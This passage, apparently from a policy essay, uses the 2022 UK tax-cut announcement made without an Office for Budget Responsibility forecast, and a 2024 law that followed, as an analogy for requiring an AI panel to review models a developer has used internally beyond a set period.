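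In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which had offered to prepare one but had to wait for a request. Government bond prices fell sharply, and investors gave the missing forecast as one reason for their alarm. A law passed in 2024 requires the office to assess major tax or spending measures if the government announces them without first requesting a forecast. An AI panel could have a similar duty to examine any model that a developer has used internally for more than a set period, whether or not the developer thinks it is near a threshold.
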